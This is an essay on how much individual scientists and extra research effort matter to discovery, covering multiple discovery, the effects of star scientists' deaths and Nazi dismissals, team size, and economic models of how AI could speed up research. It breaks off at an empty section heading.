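Some inventions could have appeared long before they did, but the reasoning behind this claim is easy to get wrong. The Roots of Progress essay *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* argues that a delay needs explaining only once the invention is technically possible and has a market. Another Roots of Progress essay warns that even a minor part or material can hold an invention back, because it has to be cheap and reliable, not just possible.

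Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate the earliest feasible date for a wide range of inventions. Most could not have come much earlier than they did, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). Powered flight, for example, needed a light, strong engine and was not feasible until the late 1880s, so the Wright brothers were only about fifteen years late in 1903. The inventions that came longest after they were feasible included reinforced concrete, the stethoscope and general anaesthesia. These dates depend on the model's judgement of what was feasible.

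Anaesthesia is a strong case. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, and in 1800 Humphry Davy suggested that surgeons might use nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, to relieve pain. Using either one required no new materials, and patients undergoing amputations clearly needed pain relief. People inhaled both substances for fun at parties, where some noticed that they felt no pain when they injured themselves. Yet Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, did not operate with ether until 1842. The dentist Horace Wells tried nitrous oxide in 1844, and the practice spread after William Morton publicly demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846.

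Hanaoka Seishū operated under general anaesthesia in Japan in 1804, four decades before Western surgeons did (Neatorama, *Ideas Behind Their Time*, 2026). He used a herbal mixture. Japan had little contact with the West, and his success did not lead Western surgeons to use anaesthesia any sooner.

Several people discovered anaesthesia independently, but much later than it could have been discovered. Removing Long, Wells or Morton would have delayed it by only a few years, but somebody who had taken Davy's suggestion seriously could have brought it forward by about forty. Counting rival discoverers would not reveal that missed opportunity.

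The waits in the table are estimates, like those for the atomic bomb.

| Discovery | What was already available | Date | Nearest rival | Plausible wait without the discoverer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | Special relativity, 1905; geometry of curved spaces | 1915 | Fierz and Pauli, 1939; Gupta and Kraichnan, mid-1950s | 20 to 40 years | Medium |
| Shannon's formula | Hartley's work, 1928 | 1948 | Laplume and others, 1948 | Less than 1 year | High |
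| Shannon's proof that good codes exist | The same | 1948 | None clear | 2 to 10 years | Low |
| Penicillin as a drug | Fleming's paper, 1929 | 1940–41 | Dubos and Waksman, with other substances | 2 to 5 years | Low |
| Ammonia in the laboratory | High-pressure chemistry, about 1900 | 1909 | Nernst, 1907 | 1 to 5 years | Medium |
| Modified mRNA | Laboratory mRNA, 1984; RNA sensors, 2004 | 2005 | None clear | 3 to 10 years | Low |
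| General anaesthesia in the West | Ether, sixteenth century; Davy's suggestion, 1800 | 1842–46 | Long, Wells and Morton, within four years of each other | Less than 5 years for any one of them | Medium |

### Scientists who could not see each other's work

Nobody can rerun history without Einstein, but war or secrecy has occasionally divided researchers into groups that did not see each other's results. Ione (1999) points out in *Multiple Discovery* that scientists normally work in a community and develop their discoveries through constant exchange. Two discoverers may therefore share a source, as Darwin and Wallace both drew on Malthus, but this is less likely when their groups cannot communicate.

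One such group worked at GCHQ, the British government's codebreaking agency. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer there, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, an idea now called public-key cryptography. He could not find a practical method, but Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined, found one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ made no practical use of the discovery at the time and kept it secret until 1997.

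American academics knew nothing of this work. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had the basic idea in 1974, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published it in 1976 along with a method like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a method essentially the same as Cocks's. Ellis was four to six years ahead, Cocks about four and Williamson about two. The Americans also thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and GCHQ apparently did not.

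If ideas like these had only a 3% chance of rediscovery each year, each would have had a 17% chance of turning up again within six years. All three did, so the yearly chance was probably much higher. But GCHQ released its papers after the ideas had become famous. If the academics had missed them, the agency might have kept them secret, and in general we are least likely to hear about secret discoveries that nobody repeats.

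The hydrogen bomb gives five reruns of a sort. Several countries separately arrived at the key idea that made a large one possible.

| Country | People usually credited | Key idea | First successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller | Early 1951 | November 1952 |
| Soviet Union | Andrei Sakharov, Yakov Zeldovich and colleagues | Spring 1954 | November 1955 |
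| Britain | William Penney's team; individual credit disputed | About 1955 | November 1957 |
| China | Yu Min's group | Late 1965 | June 1967 |
| France | Michel Carayol | 1967 | August 1968 |

The Americans had been looking for the idea since 1942 and took about nine years to find it. The Soviet group followed about three years later. Klaus Fuchs could not have given them the idea, since British police arrested him in February 1950, a year before the Americans had it. But historians still argue about what else the Soviet scientists learned, and every country after the first knew that an answer existed. By some French accounts, Carayol's colleagues took his proposal seriously only after a British scientist hinted that it was right. There is good evidence that able teams will find an idea once they know it exists and their governments want it badly, but weaker evidence that they will find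 one nobody knows to look for.

Soviet and Western mathematicians were partly cut off from each other for much longer, and they independently reached some of the same important results. Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources, in Leningrad in 1939, and George Dantzig developed it in the United States in 1947. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Canada and Leonid Levin in Moscow each showed that a fast solution to any one of certain hard problems would give a fast solution to a huge family of others.

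Other discoveries were not made independently elsewhere. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whose study Clancy summarises, describe the school of mathematicians that Andrei Kolmogorov built in Moscow from the 1930s. His student Vladimir Arnold solved a famous problem from 1900 and founded a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than would be expected from how many of them there were. When contact resumed around 1990, Americans began citing Soviet papers much more often. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and found that Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on such questions.

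Yet Clancy notes that the new ideas did not obviously transform American mathematics. The number of papers and the citations to them changed little. Perhaps the most important ideas had already reached America, or Americans had found their own versions. Clancy suggests taking the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and checking how many had a Western counterpart, which would be a much better test than a few anecdotes.

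The First World War split science more abruptly. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and that the share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85%. They also translated paper titles into English and compared them. Before 1914, American titles were about as similar to the closest titles from Germany and its allies as to the closest American ones. During the war, their similarity to enemy titles fell steadily, and it did not fully recover when the journals began arriving again.

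This supports the idea that the rediscovery rate can fall when two groups lose contact. However, titles show only the subject of a paper, and the war gave each side different problems to solve. The study shows that the two sides' research diverged, but not how many discoveries one side made and the other missed.

*Progression of the Inevitable* argues that separated continents developed technologies in a similar order in ancient times. Even if that is right, a similar order is little evidence of how long an invention would have been delayed without its inventor. People in Mesoamerica invented writing independently of those in Mesopotamia, but more than two thousand years later.

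### Are unrecognised ideas the fragile ones?

Clancy suggests that the discoveries most at risk of a long delay are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are made. If an idea looks minor, only one person may be working on it, and if she gives up, it could be a long time before anyone else tries.

Several discoveries that people already wanted had rivals or successors within a few years. Chemists knew that ammonia mattered, engineers knew they needed a theory of communication, and governments knew they wanted a hydrogen bomb. But Mendel's ratios were not rediscovered for 34 years, and penicillin went undeveloped for a decade because few people thought it would make a useful drug. Karikó struggled for years to get grants for her work on mRNA.

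Other cases fit less well. Merkle's instructor at Berkeley showed little interest in public-key cryptography and GCHQ did not use it, yet others rediscovered it within a few years. Physicists knew that gravity was an important problem, and several were working on it, but they were not close to general relativity. Doctors knew that painless surgery would be valuable, but they seem to have doubted that it was possible, much as physicists before 1939 did not expect a nucleus to split. So the fragile ideas may include some that were obviously valuable but seemed out of reach. This is only a suggestion, because the cases are few and all famous.

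Potter doubts that the risk Clancy describes is large. His list of historic inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* includes some whose importance people recognised only later, such as electrical induction (producing a current with a changing magnetic field), which Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry discovered independently in the early 1830s. Multiple invention was still common across the whole list. Potter calls this weak evidence because he did not separate the inventions that people valued in advance from those they did not, and he thinks doing so would be very hard.

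His list also cannot include important inventions that nobody has made yet. A similar list from 1840 would have left out general anaesthesia, although surgeons could have been using it for forty years.

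## How much do leading scientists matter to their fields?

Einstein and Mendel are exceptional, so their stories can't show how much a typical leading scientist matters. Economists have gathered broader evidence by following hundreds of research topics and university departments that lost a leading scientist to death or politics. The loss usually hurts the scientist's co-authors and department, but it may not hurt the field.

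### How unequal is scientific output?

In 1926 Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had published. He found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly the number with one paper divided by n². The table applies this rule to a small field in which 100 people have written one paper and nobody has written more than ten.

| Papers per author | Authors | Papers in total |
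|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 87 |
| All | 155 | 294 |

The 19 authors with four or more papers are 12% of the group and wrote 38% of the papers. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price proposed a steeper rule, that half of all papers come from the square root of the total number of authors. For 155 authors that would be about 12 people, but the top 12 in the table wrote 82 papers, or 28%. The two rules differ, but both describe a field in which a few people publish far more than the rest.

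Unequal output doesn't prove that scientists' counterfactual contributions differ by as much. A chemist with a hundred papers may have published many of them only a month before a rival would have. The head of a large laboratory also puts her name on papers that her students mostly wrote.

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought that leading scientists could not have managed without everyone else. He wrote, as quoted in The Spectator (1972), that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of men "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". The *Ortega hypothesis* is the claim that great discoveries rest on a mass of modest results by ordinary researchers.

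Jonathan and Stephen Cole, two American sociologists, tested the idea that leading scientists depend on the work of ordinary researchers by looking at whose work physicists cite. If the idea were right, the leaders' papers should often cite ordinary researchers. Instead, Cole and Cole (1972) concluded in *The Ortega Hypothesis* that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries build. Even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. The Coles also suggested that science might do just as well with fewer scientists, and some scientists objected.

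Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on papers from 2003 across many sciences. They agreed with the Coles, finding that highly cited papers cite other highly cited work more often than moderately cited papers do.

If the Coles are right, a million extra researchers of average ability would add less than you would expect from their number. But citations include only the work that authors choose to credit. Scientists tend to cite a famous scientist rather than an obscure one for the same point, and they rarely cite the person who kept the instrument working. Alwin Mittasch's thousands of catalyst tests made cheap ammonia possible, but most of them failed, so few people would have cited them individually. Even if 5% of researchers do all the work that matters, nobody knows in advance which 5%, so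 a government that halved the number of young scientists would probably lose some future leaders.

### What happens when a star dies?

The sudden death of a leading scientist is close to an experiment, because the timing of a heart attack doesn't depend on how the research is going. Comparing fields that have a leading scientist with fields that don't proves little, because able scientists choose promising fields.

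Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, applied this idea to American medical research. They used citations, grants, patents and prizes to identify 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. Azoulay and colleagues followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors at medical schools and compared them with similar scientists whose elite co-authors had lived.

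After the loss of a leading scientist, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% and did not recover, counting papers in more highly cited journals more heavily. Some of the fall was unavoidable because they could no longer write new papers with the star, but their output without the star also fell, by about 5%. Each star had 47 of these co-authors on average, so the combined loss was about as large as if nearly four of them had stopped working.

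The stars' ideas seem to explain their co-authors' losses better than the stars' patronage does. Co-authors lost no more if the star had sat on grant panels or been among the best funded. Losses were larger when other scientists had cited the star heavily, and they reached 12% among co-authors who worked on the most similar topics. Co-authors at the star's institution lost no more than those far away. However, Azoulay and colleagues could not test every form of patronage, such as informal appeals to journal editors.

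Everyone in that study had worked with the star. Rivals, and people who had stayed away because of the star, might have reacted differently. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) therefore looked at the star's field instead of the star's collaborators. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

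Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent life scientists ("stars") who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after a long illness. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, a computer program found other papers on the same topic by comparing their words and subject headings, without using authorship or citations. Each set of related papers formed a small subfield, averaging about 76 papers by the time the star died. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 others whose stars had lived.

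After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Neither figure includes the star's own papers. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the 8.6% increase added more papers than the 20.7% decrease removed. The total rose by about 5%, although that could be chance. The collaborators' decrease is larger than the 8% in the earlier study because it covers only papers on the star's topic, and some collaborators had probably turned to other topics.

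Judging by citations, many of the additional papers by non-collaborators were important. The number that later ranked in the top 1% of all biomedical papers by citations rose by 38%, and the number in the next 4% rose by 26%. The number outside the top quarter did not clearly change. Most of the extra work came from people who had done little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. These newcomers took up the subfield's central questions, but they cited newer research and relied less on the star's papers.

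Few of the stars were in a position to keep non-collaborators out of their fields directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on a federal grant panel, and another three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think non-collaborators preferred not to challenge such a prominent scientist. Their evidence is that non-collaborators' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star in the more highly cited half. The rise for the other half was about 4%, which could be chance. Non-collaborators also seemed slower to enter fields where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, but the differences were not always statistically clear.

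These findings don't show that science would be better off without its leading figures. The newcomers did not publish more overall. They wrote papers in the star's subfield instead of elsewhere, so the subfield gained at least partly at the expense of other subjects. In an earlier draft, Azoulay and colleagues call it quite unlikely that stars do more harm than good, and suggest only that they hold on to their position "a bit too long". The median star died at 61, so the study measures what a field loses or gains after it has already absorbed the star's best-known work. To measure how much the star had mattered to the field overall, we would need to know how it would have developed if the star had never entered it.

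The results also come from only one part of science. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying them to mathematics, where people often work alone or in very small groups, or to particle physics, where a few huge teams share the equipment. If a field depends on one accelerator, whoever controls it probably decides who succeeds a leading scientist.

### Dismissals and bombs in Germany

The Nazi government's dismissal of scientists provides a harsher test of how much leading scientists matter. In April 1933, the government passed a law to dismiss Jewish and politically suspect civil servants, including university professors. By 1940, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 15% of their physicists, 14% of their chemists and 19% of their mathematicians. The dismissed physicists, who included Einstein, Szilard and Wigner, had received 64% of the citations to work published before 1933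 by all physicists at these universities.

The losses were very uneven. Heidelberg dismissed 60% of its mathematicians and almost 10% of its chemists but none of its physicists. A few years later, Allied bombs destroyed some science buildings completely and left others untouched. Luck largely determined which laboratories survived, because universities were not on the target lists and navigation was so poor that a 1941 raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart also hit 25 other cities.

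This allowed the economist Fabian Waldinger to compare the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012), an early version of the study, followed 5,716 scientists in 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. The published version (Waldinger 2016) reports that losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that output stayed lower. Output fell by 0.05 standard deviations when a department lost 10% of its buildings, and later recovered.

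A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ in output. If output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would move a department from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, and a fall of 0.05 would move it to the 48th. Departments averaged about ten scientists in 1931, so a 10% loss meant losing one person. When that person was among the top 5% of scientists, output fell much more in the long run, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations.

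Bombed departments had caught up by 1961, but departments that had dismissed scientists were still behind in 1980, when nearly everyone involved would have retired anyway. Waldinger attributes much of this to hiring. Good scientists want to work with other good scientists, so a department that lost its best people attracted weaker ones, who then attracted weaker ones too. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found no sign that losing able colleagues in their department made the remaining scientists publish less, which matches the finding that American co-authors at the star's own institution suffered no extra loss.

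Germany rebuilt the laboratories but did not get most of the scientists back. The lasting difference in these results therefore shows that laboratories are easier to replace than scientists, provided somebody pays for them. It doesn't show that scientists matter about four times as much as laboratories, or how much a physicist can do without a laboratory. Many of the departments also taught mathematics or theoretical physics, which may need only a library and a blackboard.

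### A department's loss and the world's

Waldinger's figures measure the losses to departments that dismissed scientists, which can be larger than the losses to their fields. Suppose a chemist would have written ten good papers in Berlin, but the government dismisses her and she writes nine in Chicago. Berlin loses ten papers, but chemistry loses only one. If a brilliant student who would have joined her in Berlin follows her to Chicago, Berlin's ranking falls further, but chemistry loses nothing more.

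Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated and found university posts abroad. By 1944 about 133,000 German Jewish émigrés had reached the United States, including roughly 2,400 academics, according to a review of Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*. Moser and her colleagues compared the branches of chemistry in which émigré chemists had worked with those of other German chemists, and found that patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' branches after 1933. The increase came mainly from inventors who were new to those branches, not from greater output by those already there.

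The United States therefore gained some of what Germany lost. But as with the newcomers in medical research, inventors who moved into the émigrés' branches may have left others. The 31% figure is therefore good evidence that a few people can change what many others work on, but weaker evidence that they increased the total amount of invention. The dismissals also harmed science in ways that no comparison between countries can show, since some scientists died in concentration camps or by suicide, and others lost years to finding a new country and a new job.

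The atomic bomb is the clearest case in which scientists' emigration mattered more for where research was done than for how much was done in total. Frisch and Peierls would presumably have been just as capable in Germany, but their calculation could have helped the Germans if they had done it there.

Migration can also help people who would otherwise have done little research. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule studied people who competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each year's contestants face the same six problems, for a maximum of 42 points, so the score gives a rough measure of ability before their careers begin. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.5% more citations. But contestants from poor countries published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations than contestants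 from rich countries with the same score.

Some of them may have preferred banking or medicine, and other people may have proved the theorems they would have proved. Still, mathematics needs hardly any equipment, and these people had shown exceptional talent by the age of twenty. There were probably too few opportunities for them to do research, and mathematics would probably have moved somewhat faster if more of them had reached good universities. This is some of the best evidence that extra thinkers would add something, because it concerns people who were missing from research altogether, not people who moved between places or topics.

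### Do single researchers matter less than they used to?

Scientists increasingly work in teams. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many in 2000.

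Getting more citations per paper doesn't make teams more productive per person. If three people write a paper that earns 2.1 times the citations of a solo paper, each person's share is 0.7 of a solo paper's citations. But three people working separately might never have produced the same result, and for a hard problem that may matter more than citations per person.

Jones thinks that teams have grown because there is more to learn. Each generation adds to what is known, so the next has to study longer before it can add anything new. People can avoid some of this by specialising, but a specialist then needs colleagues who know the rest. He calls this the *burden of knowledge*. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he tested the idea on American inventors. Their age at their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, the teams behind patents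 were growing by about 17% per decade, and inventors were becoming less likely to switch fields. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that the age at which Nobel laureates and famous inventors did their great work rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

Each of these trends could have other causes. Laboratories now list as authors people they would once have thanked in a footnote, and expensive equipment takes more people to run. Young scientists may also start later because universities have lengthened their training for reasons unrelated to how much there is to learn. But Jones's theory explains all the trends at once. If it is right, individuals matter less than they did in 1905, when Einstein, at 26, knew enough physics to transform it. AI would then also have an unusual advantage, because a system that had absorbed a field's whole literature would not have to choose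 between studying longer and knowing less.

Team leaders are still hard to replace, even though teams have grown. In the study of 452 star scientists who died, the papers that defined each subfield had about four authors on average, yet the death of the senior author changed who worked on the subject for years afterwards.

Small teams may also do a different kind of work. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans calculated the disruption index for more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. As team size increased from one to fifty, papers' disruption percentile fell by about 70 points. Papers by the same scientist also tended to be less disruptive when written with a larger team. Wu and colleagues concluded that small teams more often open up new questions while large ones develop existing ideas,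 and that science needs both.

The index has serious weaknesses, as the J/psi papers show, and one of them directly affects the results on team size. A paper with a longer reference list tends to score lower, because later papers are more likely to cite something on the list. After accounting for this, Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2025), in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation*, found that the effect of team size was very small and reversed above about eight authors, where larger teams scored as slightly more disruptive.

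A great achievement can also have a low score. In 1995 Wolfgang Ketterle's group at MIT cooled a gas of sodium atoms until they behaved like a single wave, a state of matter that Einstein had predicted in the 1920s from work by Satyendra Nath Bose. The group's seven-author paper helped Ketterle win a Nobel Prize, but it scores −0.58 because later physicists cite it together with the work it built on. Physicists had had the theory for seventy years but had lacked a way to make anything cold enough.

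## What would far more thinking do to the pace of research?

Extra theorists would hardly have helped Ketterle's group cool its gas sooner, but anaesthesia needed only someone to follow up Davy's suggestion. Extra thinking would speed up research a great deal if most discoveries were like anaesthesia, but much less if most were like the cold gas.

### Searching and waiting

An idea is ripe once the facts, materials and tools it needs exist. Suppose that once an idea is ripe, the world has a constant 10% chance a year of finding it, so the average wait is ten years. If ten times as many people search independently, the average wait falls to about one year. But if the idea needs an instrument that won't exist for eight years, the total wait falls only from eighteen years to about nine.

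More researchers can speed up a field even when different teams often make the same discovery independently. Suppose ten teams are looking for the same idea, which is ready to be discovered, and each would take ten years on average by itself. The first team to find it would take one year on average. Removing one team would add only about six weeks, so no single team looks important. But adding ninety teams would cut the wait to about five weeks. If a field needs twenty such ideas, each of which depends on the one before, the search would take about twenty years with ten teams and two years with a hundred.

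Now suppose that a team also needs six months to check and publish each result, while its rivals keep searching. With ten teams, there is a 36% chance that a rival makes the same discovery during those six months. With a hundred teams, at least one rival almost always does, and on average about five do. Nearly every discovery is then a multiple and most of the successful work is duplication, but the twenty ideas take twelve years instead of thirty. Ten times as many teams make research only 2.5 times faster, because checking and publishing now take ten of the twelve years.

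Independent discoveries of the same idea can also be common where extra researchers would add almost nothing. Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission, so ten times as many physicists could have saved a few days at most. The gain from extra researchers depends on how long a discovery is possible before someone makes it, which a count of discoverers doesn't measure.

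### The research production function

Economists describe the pace of a whole field with a research production function. A common version is:

Ȧ/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip.
- Ȧ is the amount by which A rises in a year, so Ȧ/A is the yearly growth rate.
- S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers.
- α is a constant that sets how productive researchers are overall.
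- λ is the duplication parameter.
- β is how quickly growth gets harder as technology improves. If β is zero, it gets no harder.

If λ is 1, ten times the effort makes technology grow ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, it makes technology grow only about 3.2 times as fast, because 10^0.5 is about 3.2. A tenfold speed-up would then take a hundred times the effort.

The chance model of multiples gives some idea of the value of λ. If each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, the gain from doubling the number of researchers corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. If the average is 0.05, λ is about 0.96. So duplication should slow a field more when many of its discoveries are multiples.

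*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) notes that economists don't agree on a value for λ. The paper mostly uses 1 and checks its results with 0.75, at which tenfold effort gives a 5.6-fold speed-up. Bloom and colleagues also expect a sudden increase in researchers to cause more waste than a gradual one, partly because the extra recruits would be less talented. AI would avoid this talent problem, since every copy of a system is equally able. But identical copies might repeat one another's mistakes, much as other physicists shared Fermi's mistake about uranium.

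### Is research getting harder?

Bloom and colleagues asked whether a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by graduates' pay, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. (The colleagues include Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who proposed the burden of knowledge.)

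Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but their research effort rose 18-fold, so the growth rate per researcher fell by a factor of 18. Other industry-wide definitions of whose research counts give falls of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports declines in research productivity in almost every other area it covers. In the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. Cotton was a partial exception, with one of its two measures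 improving.

Taking λ as 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. If research effort jumped tenfold and then stayed constant, growth would start at ten times its old rate, slow as technology improved, and return to the old rate once A^β had risen tenfold. By these estimates, that would happen for chips only after the number of transistors had risen 100,000-fold. For the economy, it would happen once productivity had roughly doubled, which would take about 15 years if productivity had been growing by 1.8% a year before the jump.

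The faster pace will therefore last only if research effort keeps growing, which is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on the growth rate of AI effort. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that a little over a year of hardware and software improvements would allow 18 times as many artificial researchers to run at the same cost. Chipmakers needed 43 years to increase their research effort that much. If the estimate is right, AI could easily outpace the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured, but only in the thinking part of research, because artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

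The main criticism of Bloom and colleagues is that their result depends on what counts as one idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that chip researchers became 18 times less productive only if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea adds a fixed number instead, they became 64,197 times more productive, because chipmakers were adding transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. The record of transistor counts fits both assumptions. Guzey and colleagues also object that the medical figures are hard to compare with the chip figures because they count years of life gained, not percentage growth.

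Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit. They had already suggested in their paper that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose percentage growth because living standards in rich countries have grown exponentially for more than a century. They are convincing on this narrower question, since it is hard to believe that the researchers of 1971 could have kept chips improving at the same percentage rate until 2014. But their results don't show that any particular researcher now has fewer or worse ideas.

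In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used patents to try to separate the two questions. Across all American firms, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. Firms whose patents grew faster also continued to become more productive. The growth that patents did not explain declined. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones may matter more. But if their conclusion is right, AI could supply far more ideas without making the economy grow much faster, because something else is holding growth back.

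They also estimate something close to λ for a single firm. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1% more on research got about 0.26% more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was about 0.48%. At the later rate, ten times the spending would correspond to about three times as many patents. λ for a whole field could differ, because one firm's research can help or duplicate another's. The firms may also have spent more when they already had promising ideas.

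### Amdahl's law

The research production function treats effort as a single quantity, but AI may speed up only part of a project. In computing, *Amdahl's law*, which takes its name from the engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes ten months, six of thinking and four of experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes about two days, but the experiments still take four months, so the whole project runs about 2.5 times faster. Making thinking ten times faster would already make the project run 2.2 times faster, so the next tenfold improvement adds little.

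| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that people organise the work as they did before, which might not be true. For example, a laboratory that saves six months of salaries could spend the money on a second set of equipment and run two experiments at once.

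### Benjamin Jones's model

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) presents a model that allows for this. A laboratory has a fixed budget and many tasks to do. People can do all of them and machines can do some, and the laboratory chooses the mix that gives the fastest progress. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. In the model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

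Jones represents the strength of bottlenecks with a number, θ, which determines how the results of different tasks combine. For two equally important tasks with outputs x and y, the combined output is:

((x^θ + y^θ) / 2)^(1/θ)

If θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and an enormous improvement in x greatly improves the overall result. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, in which low values count for more. If x and y both start at 1, the harmonic mean only doubles even if x becomes infinite. Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a project's parts in the same way.

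In earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, Jones estimated that θ is about −1 in the typical field of science or technology. That estimate comes from differences between the people on research teams, not from giving teams better machines, so it may not apply to AI. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

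He then calculates the maximum speed-ups with θ at −1. He assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour costs, roughly the share in official statistics.

| Change | Greatest initial speed-up |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at every task they already do | 2.25 |
| AI becomes infinitely productive at half of those tasks | 1.44 |
| Machines now do half of all tasks and take over the rest, without becoming more productive | 2.25 |
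| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

Two thirds of the work still depends on people, so Amdahl's law alone would allow a speed-up of 1.5. But the laboratory no longer has to pay for the machines' share, so it can move that money to the human tasks and spend 1.5 times as much on them. This raises the total speed-up to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25.

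When infinitely productive machines also take over human tasks, the limit is:

1 / (ρ × (1 − m))²

Here m is the share of spending that goes on machines at the start, and ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. If m is one third and AI takes over half of the human tasks, research can become at most 9 times faster, however capable the AI is. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half. Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even millions of geniuses will not make research ten times faster if people still have to do more than half of their current research tasks.

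Above that point, small disagreements about what AI can do produce very different forecasts. The limit is 225 if AI takes over 90% of human tasks, but 900 if it takes over 95%. So an economist who expects research to run a few times faster and an engineer who expects hundreds of times faster may disagree only about whether AI can do a few kinds of laboratory work.

These limits apply to the initial speed-up from a given budget. Later gains will be smaller if progress becomes harder as technology advances. Jones also expects a bottleneck outside the laboratory, because the economy depends on many technologies and the slowest to improve will hold it back. Charles Jones and Tonetti call such slow parts "weak links" and find that these limit growth even when machines do most tasks, though they describe their numbers as very preliminary.

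Much smaller speed-ups would still matter. Benjamin Jones calculates that if growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15 times.

### What limits the returns to intelligence?

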